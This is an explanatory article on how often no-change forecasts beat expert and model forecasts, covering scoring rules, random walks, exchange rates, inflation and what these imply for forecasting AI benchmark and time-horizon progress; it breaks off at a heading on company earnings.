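# How often no-change forecasts beat experts, and what that means for AI timelines

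## What a no-change forecast is and how it is scored

A no-change forecast is the prediction that a quantity will keep its latest value, or that an event will not happen in the period in question. Anyone can make one without knowing the subject, so meteorologists, economists and political scientists use it as a baseline and compare its errors with those of experts and models. The American Meteorological Society's *Glossary of Meteorology* calls the weather version a persistence forecast and describes it as a common yardstick for other methods, especially over very short periods. How often experts beat it varies widely by field.

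Exchange rates are the best-known case in which a no-change forecast is hard to beat. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* gives an example with about 4,000 daily values of one exchange rate. Past changes in the rate have no detectable relation to later ones, so the natural forecast for tomorrow is today's rate. Economists call such a series a random walk. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, calls it well known that the random-walk (no-change) forecast does better than any economic model, though later researchers claim to have found exceptions.

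By contrast, scores on an AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems, can rise quickly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. When ARC Prize (2026), which runs the benchmark, launched it on 25 March 2026, frontier AI scored 0.26%. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test set-up and 99.9% on a set-up that let the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even using the lower score, a no-change forecast made in March would have been wrong by 62 percentage points within six months.

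### Four rules under one name

Writers who say "persistence" beat the experts may mean any of four rules. An invented example shows how much the rules' forecasts can differ. Suppose a system scores 20, 22, 21, 30 and 32 on a test over five quarters, and the question is whether it will score above 34 next quarter.

| Rule | What it assumes | Next score | Chance of a score above 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
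| No-change forecast of a level | The latest value stays | 32 | None: 32 is too low |
| Trend forecast | The recent rate of change continues | 35 | The rule implies "yes" |
| No-change forecast of an event | The event does not happen | (none) | 0% |
| Base-rate forecast | The event happens as often as it did in comparable past cases | (none) | 25% |

The trend forecast extends the average rise of 3 points per quarter (12 points over four quarters). The base rate comes from counting past changes. A score above 34 needs a rise of more than 2 points, and only one of the four past changes (from 21 to 30) was that large. The two no-change rules agree here, but they differ when "yes" is the answer that means no change. If the question were whether the score will still be above 30, the level rule would give "yes", while always answering no would give "no".

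Suppose the next score is 36 and an expert had predicted 34. The expert missed by 2 points, the no-change forecast by 4 and the trend forecast by 1. Whether persistence beat the expert therefore depends on whether it means that the level stays the same or that the trend continues. Which rule tends to be more accurate depends on the size of the drift (the average change per period) relative to the random ups and downs, and on how far ahead the forecast is.

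Each rule also depends on a choice about the data. In *Notes on the random walk model*, Nau says the obvious estimate of drift is the slope of a line from the first value to the last, and warns that it is very sensitive to how much history is used. In the invented series, the last change alone gives a forecast of 34 and the last two give 37.5, which reverses the answer to the question. The trend rule can also fail badly. ARC Prize's *Results* include a score of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. A straight line from March's 0.26% through that score reaches only about 12% by 2 September. The slope is rough because the list mixes test set-ups, but the forecast is around 50 points too low.

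A base-rate forecast depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that count as comparable. Even "the latest value" can be ambiguous. Many economists forecast the average exchange rate over a month, and "no change" can then mean last month's average or the rate on its last day. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a calculation that the last day's rate gives a squared error 44% lower than last month's average does if daily rates follow a random walk. All the studies of average rates in the paper's survey had used the previous period's average as their baseline, whether monthly, quarterly or annual. A model with no predictive ability could beat that baseline just by using more recent data.

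### Errors and skill

The absolute error of a forecast is the size of the miss. The squared error is the miss multiplied by itself, so one miss of 8 degrees counts as much as sixteen misses of 2. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, uses ten days of temperatures to illustrate both in its guide to checking forecasts. The observed values in °C are −1, 8, 12, 13, 18, 10, 16, 19, 23 and 24, and the forecasts are 5, 10, 9, 15, 22, 13, 17, 17, 19 and 23. The average absolute error is 2.8 degrees and the average squared error is 10.

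Whether that is good depends on how hard the temperatures were to predict. The usual remedy is to measure skill, the share of a baseline's error that the forecaster removes:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, or 100%. A skill of zero means the forecaster was as accurate as the baseline, and a negative skill means the forecaster was less accurate. Some researchers instead report the forecaster's error divided by the baseline's, so a ratio below 1 means the forecaster was more accurate.

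If we treat the ten days as consecutive, we can score a no-change forecast from the second day on. Another possible baseline is the long-run average for the place, which meteorologists call climatology (see *Climatological forecast* in the Glossary of Meteorology). It is like a base rate, but for a quantity such as temperature. Elsewhere in its guide, CAWCR assumes an average of 14 °C.

| Forecast for days 2 to 10 | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Forecaster's skill against it (squared error) |
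|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | 2.4 | 7.1 | |
| Same as the day before | 4.6 | 27.7 | 74% |
| Always 14 °C | 4.8 | 31.4 | 77% |
| Halfway between those two | 3.7 | 18.2 | 61% |

The forecaster wins every comparison, but the margin depends on the rule used as the reference and on the error measure. Against "same as the day before", skill is 74% in squared error but only 46% in absolute error, because two large misses, of 9 and 8 degrees, account for more than half of the no-change rule's squared error. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports that meteorologists generally agree the most accurate naive method should be the reference, and adds that a blend of the two rules is more accurate than either alone. Even the crude blend in the table has a third less squared error than the no-change rule. An expert who beats the no-change forecast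 may therefore still do worse than another simple rule.

### Scoring probabilities

The standard measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In an example from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, a forecaster who puts 90% on an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

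Suppose events of some kind happen with frequency p, and a forecaster gives every question the same probability q. A share p of the questions then scores (1 − q)² and the rest score q². The average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Always answering "no" means setting q to 0, which gives a score of p. The best constant forecast is the true frequency, q = p, which scores p(1 − p). The gap is p², which is very small for rare events (0.10 against 0.09 when p is 10%) and substantial for common ones (0.50 against 0.25 when p is 50%). By the same formula, a base-rate forecast scores worse than "always no" if the reference class suggests a frequency more than twice the true one.

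Tetlock and colleagues used both baselines on real questions. In 1988 and 1997 forecasters judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the following 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also judged which borders would change. At 25 years the nuclear events had happened in 12% of cases, so "always no" scored 0.12 and the base rate scored 0.10. Border changes had happened in 23% of cases, so "always no" scored 0.23 and the base rate 0.17. The forecasters averaged 0.15 on borders, an error about a third lower than that of "always no" but only about an eighth lower than that of the base rate. The comparison with the base rate is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because Tetlock and colleagues calculated the base rates from the outcomes, which nobody could have known in 1997.

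When an event is rare, even unskilled forecasts can be right a high percentage of the time. The classic example is the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing in 1884 for eighteen regions of the United States. According to the table reproduced in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were right. But only 51 tornadoes occurred, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

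Finley's forecasts were still informative, since a tornado followed 28% of the "yes" forecasts and fewer than 1% of the "no" forecasts. Replacing each "yes" with 28% and each "no" with 0.9% would have given a Brier score of 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 for the base rate and the 0.0182 for "always no", though these percentages also rely on hindsight. Finley lost to the no-change rule because the forecasts expressed too much certainty. But "always no" would have missed all 51 tornadoes, while Finley predicted 28 of them, and that difference matters more than the score to anyone deciding whether to take shelter.

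The same caution applies to AI forecasters. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models with a base rate on the same questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a language model without the study's extra training had a Brier score of 0.186 on questions of which 28.5% came out "yes". On the same questions, "always no" would have scored 0.285 and the base rate 0.204. The model's error was 35% lower than that of "always no" but only 9% lower than that of the base rate. Training the model to lower its Brier score brought it to 0.165, a skill of 19% against the base rate.

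### One expert, a group or a model

Whether a no-change forecast beats "experts" also depends on whether the experts are scored individually or as a group. In the invented test score example, the outcome was 36 and the no-change forecast was 32, a miss of 4 points. If three experts had predicted 27, 34 and 44, their misses would be 9, 2 and 8 points, an average of 6.3. The no-change forecast would beat two of the three experts, and its miss would be smaller than their average miss. But it would lose to the group's median forecast of 34, which misses by only 2.

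The squared error of a group's mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts around that mean, so the mean can never do worse than the average member. In this example, the members' average is 49.7, the spread is 48.7, and the mean forecast of 35 has a squared error of 1. Tetlock and colleagues found that combining enough forecasts beat both the average individual and the base rate, on nuclear weapons and on borders, at all three horizons. Picking out the best expert afterwards is a weak test of expertise, because in a large enough group somebody will beat the baseline by luck.

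No-change forecasts are also compared with statistical models. The exchange-rate puzzle that Rossi reviews is about economic models, and a model doing worse than a no-change forecast does not show how well a currency trader would do.

Betting on the more common outcome is not enough to beat market prices. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, 73.3% of resolved markets have ended in "no". Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* describes a bot, built by the artist Sterling Crispin, that buys only "no" and has lost money. Other bettors also know that most things do not happen, so the price of "no" is already high. If a contract that pays a dollar on "no" costs 75 cents and "no" comes up 73.3% of the time, the buyer loses 1.7 cents on average.

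### How the choice of questions can decide the winner

Because "always no" scores p, its score depends heavily on which questions people write. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus resolve "yes", according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), which is close to the Polymarket figure. That share reflects what people find worth asking, so it doesn't measure how often the world changes in general.

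Tetlock and colleagues faced this problem when they chose countries. Their 1997 list had 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, two of which (Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, so "always no" scores about 0.095. If they had asked about some 200 states, including Iceland and Fiji, "always no" would have scored 0.01 with the same two events. They deliberately picked topics on which change was uncommon but not extremely rare, and they concede that a sceptic could say this unfairly favoured the forecasters.

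The mix of questions can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster is perfect on the rare events but only matches the base rate on the coin tosses, for an average score of 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10, so it looks better. With 90 rare events and 10 coin tosses, the first scores 0.025 and the second 0.058, which reverses the ranking even though neither forecaster's skill on either type of question has changed.

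Thresholds and deadlines work in the same way. For a March 2026 question on whether any AI system would pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3, the no-change answer would have been right with a deadline at the end of July but wrong with one at the end of September. The top score in ARC Prize's July list was 30.16%. A set of questions with mostly short deadlines would have favored the no-change forecast over forecasts of rapid progress, and longer deadlines would have done the reverse. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival camps take turns nominating questions, so that their biases in choosing them offset each other.

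## When no change is the best forecast in theory

Predicting no change can be the most accurate forecast even when the quantity is certain to change. An expert who predicts a change does better than the no-change forecast when the prediction is about right, and worse when it is in the wrong direction or too large. For squared errors, simple algebra gives the exact point at which the gains in accuracy outweigh the losses.

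### How good a predicted change has to be

Let D be the change that occurs and f the change an expert predicts, and let E stand for the average over many forecasts. The no-change forecast has an average squared error of E[D²]. The expert's is

E[(D − f)²] = E[D²] − 2E[Df] + E[f²]

The expert's error is the smaller of the two only if

E[Df] ÷ E[f²] > 1/2

This ratio is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin in a plot of actual changes against predicted ones. Roughly, more than half of the change an expert predicts has to happen for the expert to beat a no-change forecast.

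Suppose a price rises or falls by $10 every year with equal probability. An expert always predicts a $10 move and gets the direction right 70% of the time. The expert's squared error is 0 when the direction is right and 400 when it is wrong (a miss of $20), for an average of 120. The no-change forecast has a squared error of 100 every year, so the expert does worse despite always getting the size right and usually the direction. The slope of actual changes on predicted changes is 0.4. To match the no-change forecast, the expert would have to get the direction right 75% of the time, which would raise the slope to 0.5.

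The expert can fix this by predicting smaller changes. Multiplying each predicted change by the slope works best, and here that gives predicted moves of $4. The squared error is then 36 in the good years and 196 in the bad ones, an average of 84, so the expert beats the no-change forecast without any new information. In practice the expert has to estimate the slope from past forecasts, and a short record gives a poor estimate.

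Averaging several experts has a similar effect, because their disagreements partly cancel out and the average predicts a smaller change. If three such experts make independent mistakes, their average forecast has a squared error of 64, compared with 100 for the no-change forecast. Real experts read the same news and make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

These results hold only for squared error. The expert's original forecast has the smallest average absolute error, at $6, compared with $8.40 for the shrunken forecast and $10 for the no-change forecast.

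Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fitted lines of this kind to American business forecasts from 1953 to 1963. Their correction first removes any constant bias and then rescales the predictions. They also showed that when forecasts are good, in the sense that the errors are unrelated to the predictions, actual changes must vary more than predicted ones because they include what the forecaster did not foresee. In their main comparison, six of the nine sets of predicted changes varied more than the outcomes, though errors in the starting figures may explain some of that.

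One of those sets, on consumer spending, had a slope of only 0.53 once the fitted line allowed for a constant bias, but it still easily beat the no-change forecast. Spending rose every year, by an average of $12.9 billion, and the forecasters expected an average rise of $11.2 billion. Mincer and Zarnowitz's figures imply a squared error of about 190 for the no-change forecast, against 20.7 for the forecasters. A mechanical extrapolation of past spending had a squared error of 26.7. The forecasters' error was about 89% lower than the no-change forecast's but only 23% lower than the extrapolation's, so most of their apparent skill came from knowing that spending grows.

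### When a trend forecast beats no change

Suppose a quantity changes each period by a fixed drift m plus a random shock of typical size s, its volatility. This is a random walk with drift. Over a horizon of h periods, the no-change forecast misses all the accumulated drift and all the accumulated shocks, so its average squared error is

m²h² + s²h

A trend forecast removes the first term, but the forecaster has to estimate m from past data. Averaging T past changes gives an estimate with an expected squared error of s²/T, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by h. The trend forecast's average squared error is therefore

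s²h²/T + s²h

It is smaller than the no-change forecast's when

T > (s/m)²

The horizon has dropped out. Looking further ahead changes how much the better rule wins by, but it doesn't change which rule is better.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the same expression for the trend forecast's error, with a small correction because the volatility has to be estimated, and applied it to the costs of 53 technologies. The first four rows of the table use their estimates, which are in natural logarithms, so −0.02 is a fall of about 2% a year and −0.45 a fall of 36%. The currency figures are invented, and the calculation for the last row is below.

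| Series | Drift per year | Volatility per year | Years of data a trend needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| Milk, US | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Crude oil | 0.01 | 0.07 | 49 |
| Corn, US | −0.02 | 0.17 | 72 |
| Illustrative currency | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100 |
| METR time horizon | 2.4 doublings | 1.1 doublings | 0.2 |

The long periods are rough estimates because the drifts are small and rounded. For example, a drift of 0.014 instead of 0.01 would halve oil's 49-year period. Milk and corn both became cheaper by about 2% a year, but corn's price was far more erratic. With five years of data, a trend forecast for corn has 18% more squared error than a no-change forecast at one year ahead and 87% more at five years. For computer memory, the same method has half the error of a no-change forecast at one year and a quarter at five.

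A drift can therefore be real and still not be worth using, which makes comparisons between models and the no-change forecast harder to interpret. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* explains that a larger model adds noise to its forecasts when it estimates quantities whose true value is zero, so it should be expected to lose to a simpler one. The paper adjusts the errors for this noise before testing whether the larger model has predictive value. Without such an adjustment, a narrow loss to the no-change forecast is weak evidence that a model has no predictive value.

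The currency in the table drifts by 1% a year and typically moves by 10%, so estimating its trend would take a century of data, or 400 years if the drift were half as large. Sampling more often wouldn't help, because the drift estimate uses only the first and last values. Duke University's example has roughly 4,000 daily exchange rates, but they cover only about 16 years of trading.

The AI row uses estimates from METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley. The METR time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, here 50%. METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The horizon therefore doubled 6.5 times in 2.7 years, or 2.4 times a year. Growth was uneven, with a full doubling in the seven weeks between Claude 3.7 Sonnet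 and o3 but only 0.6 of a doubling in the 16 weeks between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Treating the four steps between these five models as a random walk gives a volatility of about 1.1 doublings a year.

Four steps is a very small sample, and part of the unevenness is measurement error. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. But the result has a wide margin, since with 2.7 years of data, no change would be the better forecast only if volatility reached about 4 doublings a year.

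The (s/m)² condition assumes that the drift is constant and the shocks are independent, but constant drift looks doubtful here. METR's fitted doubling time is 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If these trends continued for a year, they would multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively. All three forecasts are far from no change, but they differ widely, and adding older data could make the forecast worse.

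The choice of scale matters too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured time horizons have grown exponentially, but equal growth in time horizons need not mean equal growth in ability. Measurement has also become a problem at the top of the range. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track were getting harder to measure.

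### Why market prices are close to random walks

Traders can profit from predictable price changes, and their trading tends to remove them. If they expect a share to go from $100 to $110 tomorrow, they buy it today and push the price up until little of the expected gain is left. Later changes come mostly from news that nobody expected. *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, 2015, reprinted from 1965) shows that, under fairly general assumptions, each price change is uncorrelated with the one before. If the expected gain is zero, today's price is the best forecast of tomorrow's in squared error.

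Samuelson also covered prices with a drift, or constant average gain. Sims (1980) made the related point in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales, which are series whose expected next value is the latest one. For example, investors may demand a return for holding a risky asset. Over a day or a month, that return is usually small compared with the random movements, so the no-change forecast remains hard to beat.

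Economic conditions may influence exchange rates even though economists have a poor record of forecasting them. In *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, Engel and West (2004) analysed models in which an asset's price depends on current and expected future conditions. If changes in those conditions are lasting, and the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the price behaves almost like a random walk because it already reflects nearly everything people can foresee. *Accounting for Exchange Rate Variability in Present-Value Models* considers whether unobserved influences that are themselves close to random walks could also cause this behaviour.

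More powerful forecasting software faces the same obstacle. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) tested large models trained on many kinds of time series and detected no skill in predicting stock-index futures, though it doesn't rule out a profitable signal. It also found a flaw in one way of scoring intraday forecasts. A rule that bet on reversals scored well, but it got 85 to 87% of that score on simulated random walks, where no rule can have any skill. The forecasts of one of the tested models, Kronos-small, had a correlation of 0.86 with that rule.

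The argument for random walks depends on people being able to trade on their forecasts. Traders who expect a share price to rise buy now, which raises today's price, but expecting a higher unemployment rate or benchmark score next year doesn't raise today's figure. Outside markets, the case for the no-change forecast therefore has to come from data.

### Quantities that return to an average

Some quantities, such as temperatures, tend to return to a stable average. After an unusually high value, they are more likely to fall than to rise further, so a trend forecast, which extends the earlier rise, will probably get the direction wrong.

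Let v be the variance of the values around their average and r the correlation between one value and the next, and suppose the correlation fades by the same factor with each further period. The average squared errors for one period ahead are:

- long-run average: v
- no change: 2v(1 − r)
- latest change repeated: 2v(1 − r)(3 − r)

For any r between 0 and 1, forecasting that the latest change will repeat gives two to three times the squared error of the no-change forecast. A trend estimated over a long record adds less error, because the ups and downs largely cancel.

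The no-change forecast beats the long-run average only if r, the correlation between the current value and the value being forecast, is above 1/2. If r is 0.8 from one year to the next, it is 0.64 at two years, 0.51 at three and 0.41 at four, so the no-change forecast is better up to three years ahead and the average is better after that. Meteorologists see the same pattern in weather, where a no-change forecast works for tomorrow but not for next month.

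Corn may be a case of this kind. Farmer and Lafond estimate that, for corn in the United States and beer in Japan, each year's shock is completely reversed the following year. If so, the shocks are not independent, and the 72 years in the table are only a rough guide. Farmer and Lafond also found good evidence, across their technologies, of shocks that tend to continue. These cause the opposite problem, making a record of a given length less informative about the drift than the formula implies.

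### After a sudden break

A model can describe the past perfectly and still fail after an abrupt change. Suppose a monthly figure fluctuates around 10, with a standard deviation of 3, until its average moves permanently to 20. A model that always forecasts 10 has an average squared error of 9 before the break and 109 in every month after it. The no-change forecast has an average squared error of 18 in every month except the month of the break, when it is 118. Over 20 months that include the break, the no-change forecast has the lower average error if the model keeps forecasting 10 for three months or more after the average moves.

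Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, call such a change a location shift and regard it as the main cause of serious failures in economic forecasting. Many standard models pull their forecasts back towards an equilibrium estimated from past data. After a shift they keep pulling towards the old equilibrium, so they repeatedly miss in the same direction. Leaving out relevant variables does much less harm as long as nothing shifts, because the forecasts become less precise but stay right on average.

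One remedy they review is differencing, which replaces the model's old averages with the latest observed values. They compare it to insurance because the forecaster accepts larger random errors in ordinary times in exchange for a faster recovery after a break. The no-change forecast is the simplest version, and it has the same weakness because it copies whatever is in the latest figure, including a temporary blip or a measurement error.

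A no-change forecast also protects only against a break in the level. If the growth rate changes, as METR's shrinking doubling times suggest, holding the level fixed doesn't help. The equivalent precaution is to extend the most recent growth rate, which also adapts quickly but is noisy because it is estimated from a few observations.

A controlled test shows that simple rules do not always recover fastest after a shift in a series' level. *SynForecast* (2026) simulated 300 monthly series of 144 observations each, then made copies that were identical except for one such shift. It compared three methods on the last 18 months: a seasonal rule that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, a neural network, and AutoETS, a statistical method that uses the whole history. The shift did not affect the seasonal rule unless it fell within the year before the forecasts began. But when the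 shift came six months before the forecasts began, AutoETS coped far better than the other two methods. The seasonal rule was still copying six months of values from before the shift.

### Events with a constant or rising chance

When the question is whether an event will happen, the no-change forecast is always "no". If the event has the same chance p each year, independently of earlier years, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance, which is the chance that "no" is wrong, and includes a case where the yearly chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a year.

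| Yearly chance | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| Constant 3% | 3% | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| Rising from 1% | 1% | 14% | 43% | 97% |

Suppose an event has a constant 3% chance of happening each year. Someone who answers "no" to a new one-year question every January, and stops once the event happens, will be wrong at most once in 25 years. But "no" to a single question covering all 25 years is more likely to be wrong than right. A good record on short questions is therefore weak evidence that the same answer will be right over a long period.

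The two lower rows are almost identical after five years, so a forecaster could not distinguish them by counting events up to that point. By year 25 they are 44 percentage points apart. Suppose a forecaster has followed many cases with the rising chance for ten years. Dividing the number of events by the total years the cases were at risk gives a base rate of about 5% a year, but the true chance in year 11 is 11%. If the event has not yet happened in a given case, the base rate implies a 41% chance over the next ten years, while the true chance is 82%. The base-rate forecast is still much better than "no", but it is too low because it averages in the earlier years, when the risk was lower.

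The problem is worst when the event is a growing quantity crossing a threshold. For example, METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 5.3 hours. If the leading time horizon doubles every 131 days, with the rough volatility above, the chance that it exceeds 40 hours, a working week, is about 3% after six months, 46% after a year and 83% after 18 months. No past crossings exist from which to estimate these chances. Laplace's rule gives an unprecedented event a chance above zero, but it also assumes that the underlying chance is constant.

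### Conditions to check against the evidence

Each of these needs only a record of forecasts, outcomes or past values:

- **Predicted and actual changes.** If the slope through the origin is below 1/2, no change beats the expert in squared error.
- **Length of the record.** If it is shorter than (s/m)² periods, no change should beat a trend forecast, provided the drift is steady and the shocks are independent.
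- **Correlation at the forecast's horizon.** For a quantity that returns to a stable average, a value below 1/2 favors that average over no change.
- **Runs of errors in one direction.** They suggest a break that the forecaster has not yet taken into account.
- **Event chance over the whole period.** Once the yearly chances compound to more than 50%, "no" is the less likely answer.
- **Event rates early and late in the record.** A clear rise means that the overall base rate is probably too low.

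## Professional forecasts of prices, growth and earnings

Economic forecasters publish their numbers on a fixed schedule, and official statistics later show how far off they were. Researchers can therefore compare decades of professional forecasts with a no-change forecast. Experts usually beat it when they have information about the current quarter or year that isn't in the latest published figure. Their advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead, and in some fields it disappears.

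### Exchange rates

The best-known comparison, *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), tested economic models rather than people. It applied three leading models to the dollar's value against the German mark, the yen, the pound and a weighted basket of currencies. The models explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also included trade balances. The data began in March 1973, at the start of the floating-rate period. Meese and Rogoff first estimated each model on data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time and repeated the exercise until June 1981.

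Meese and Rogoff also gave the models a large advantage. Forecasting next year's exchange rate with such a model requires next year's money supply, incomes and interest rates, and they supplied the true figures. Even so, no economic model in their main comparison had a smaller error than the no-change forecast at any horizon. The table shows one variant, in which price levels replaced the money supplies. The errors are root mean squares (the square root of the average squared error), roughly in per cent, and "best model" means whichever of the three turned out most accurate.

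| Dollar against | No change, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | No change, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Basket | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

This variant allows 36 comparisons across three models, four exchange rates and three published horizons. The no-change forecast was more accurate in 35 and tied in one. At twelve months, even the best model had between 19% (basket) and 52% (pound) more squared error than the no-change forecast.

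Meese and Rogoff tried many other versions and found a few that beat the no-change forecast. One model did so by 2% for the currency basket at twelve months, and one purely statistical method did so by 4.8% for the yen. With so many combinations tested, a few such results could easily be luck. The basket was also the only series for which they used monthly averages of daily rates, which makes the no-change forecast easier to beat.

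The no-change forecast was also inaccurate, with a typical miss of 18% for the yen over a year. The currencies did not behave exactly like random walks. If monthly changes were independent, the twelve-month error would be about 3.5 times the one-month error, but it was 3.9 to 4.9 times, which suggests that movements tended to continue in the same direction. Forecasters could not easily have exploited this, since adding an estimated drift improved the pound forecasts by only about 0.5% at six and twelve months and made those for the yen and the basket much worse. The test period contains fewer than five separate years, so the twelve-month results are much less certain than the number of monthly forecasts suggests.

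The study's closest equivalent to a professional forecast was the forward rate, the exchange rate that traders agree on today for a trade at a later date. It beat the no-change forecast only for the German mark twelve months ahead.

In *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether the models were correct but had too little data to estimate their coefficients. They took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead. The models still lost at horizons under twelve months, but by less as the horizon approached a year, and beyond a year they sometimes won. *Was It Real?* (1985) reports that the dollar models did somewhat less badly in later data.

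Thirty years after the original test, Rossi reviewed the newer research and reran the main comparisons. Her answer to whether exchange rates are predictable was "it depends". The most promising models used a country's net foreign assets or a Taylor rule, a formula for how central banks set interest rates, but they succeeded only in some countries and for short periods. Models based on price levels or money supplies typically failed at horizons shorter than two or three years. The hardest baseline to beat was a random walk without drift, as expected when the drift is too small to estimate. According to Rossi, Federal Reserve staff typically hold the dollar constant in their main projection.

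### Inflation

No-change forecasts have also done well for inflation. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Atkeson and Ohanian compared models built on the Phillips curve with a forecast that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. The Phillips curve is the supposed relation between unemployment and inflation, and these models predict rising inflation when unemployment falls below a certain level. The comparison covered about 15 years of US data, starting in 1984 according to the San Francisco Fed (2002). None of the Phillips-curve forecasts, including those by the Federal Reserve Board, was more accurate than the no-change forecast. They were no better than a coin toss at predicting a change in the inflation rate.

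Surveys of forecasters have a better record than the models. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked American economists in universities and business for quarterly predictions since 1968. *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010) compared the survey's median forecast of consumer price inflation with two simple rules from late 1995 to early 2010. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points, with inflation measured from quarter to quarter at an annual rate.

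| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | 2 quarters on | 3 quarters on | 4 quarters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Latest known quarter | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Median of the last 20 quarters | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The forecasters' skill relative to the latest quarter's figure was 51% for the current quarter and 24 to 30% for later quarters. Relative to the median of the past five years, it was 39% for the current quarter and about zero for later ones. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir call both rules "no-change" forecasts, but the five-year median is closer to a long-run average.

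Quarterly inflation varied almost randomly around a stable level. If quarters were independent and normally distributed, repeating the latest quarter's figure would produce an average error about 1.41 times as large as forecasting the average. The ratio in the table is 1.37 to 1.41 beyond the current quarter. The experts therefore beat the latest figure mainly by ignoring most of the latest change in inflation, as the five-year median also does.

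This also helps explain why a no-change rule did well in Atkeson and Ohanian's test and badly in Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's. Atkeson and Ohanian carried forward a whole year's inflation, which cancelled out much of the quarterly noise. They also compared the rule with Phillips-curve models, which had to estimate how unemployment affects inflation, whereas Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir compared it with survey panellists, who could use whatever information and judgment they liked.

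Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared many methods and found that surveys beat models, often by a wide margin. *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* also ranks surveys first, and finds little gain from combining them with other methods. But Faust and Wright could match the survey using only two of its numbers, the forecasters' estimate of inflation in the current quarter and their long-run forecast. Their "glide path" moves from the first number to the second over the following quarters, for example from 4% to 2%. So most of the forecasters' useful knowledge seems to be about where inflation is now and where it will settle.

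The long-run number is useful only while inflation settles there. US consumer prices rose by 1.4% in 2020, 7.0% in 2021, 6.5% in 2022 and 3.4% in 2023. Forecasting each year's inflation to equal the previous year's would have missed by 5.6, 0.5 and 3.1 percentage points in 2021, 2022 and 2023. A constant forecast of 2% would have missed by 5.0, 4.5 and 1.4 points. Both rules missed the surge. The no-change rule was accurate again within a year, as simple rules often are after an abrupt change, but then missed much of the fall.

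*Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) compares professional forecasters' survey predictions of average inflation over the next twelve months with those of a neural-network model of trend inflation. The model was much more accurate while inflation rose, but the professionals anticipated the fall better. Forecasters who expect inflation to return to normal would produce this pattern. However, this is a single episode, and the model is not a no-change rule.

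### Company earnings

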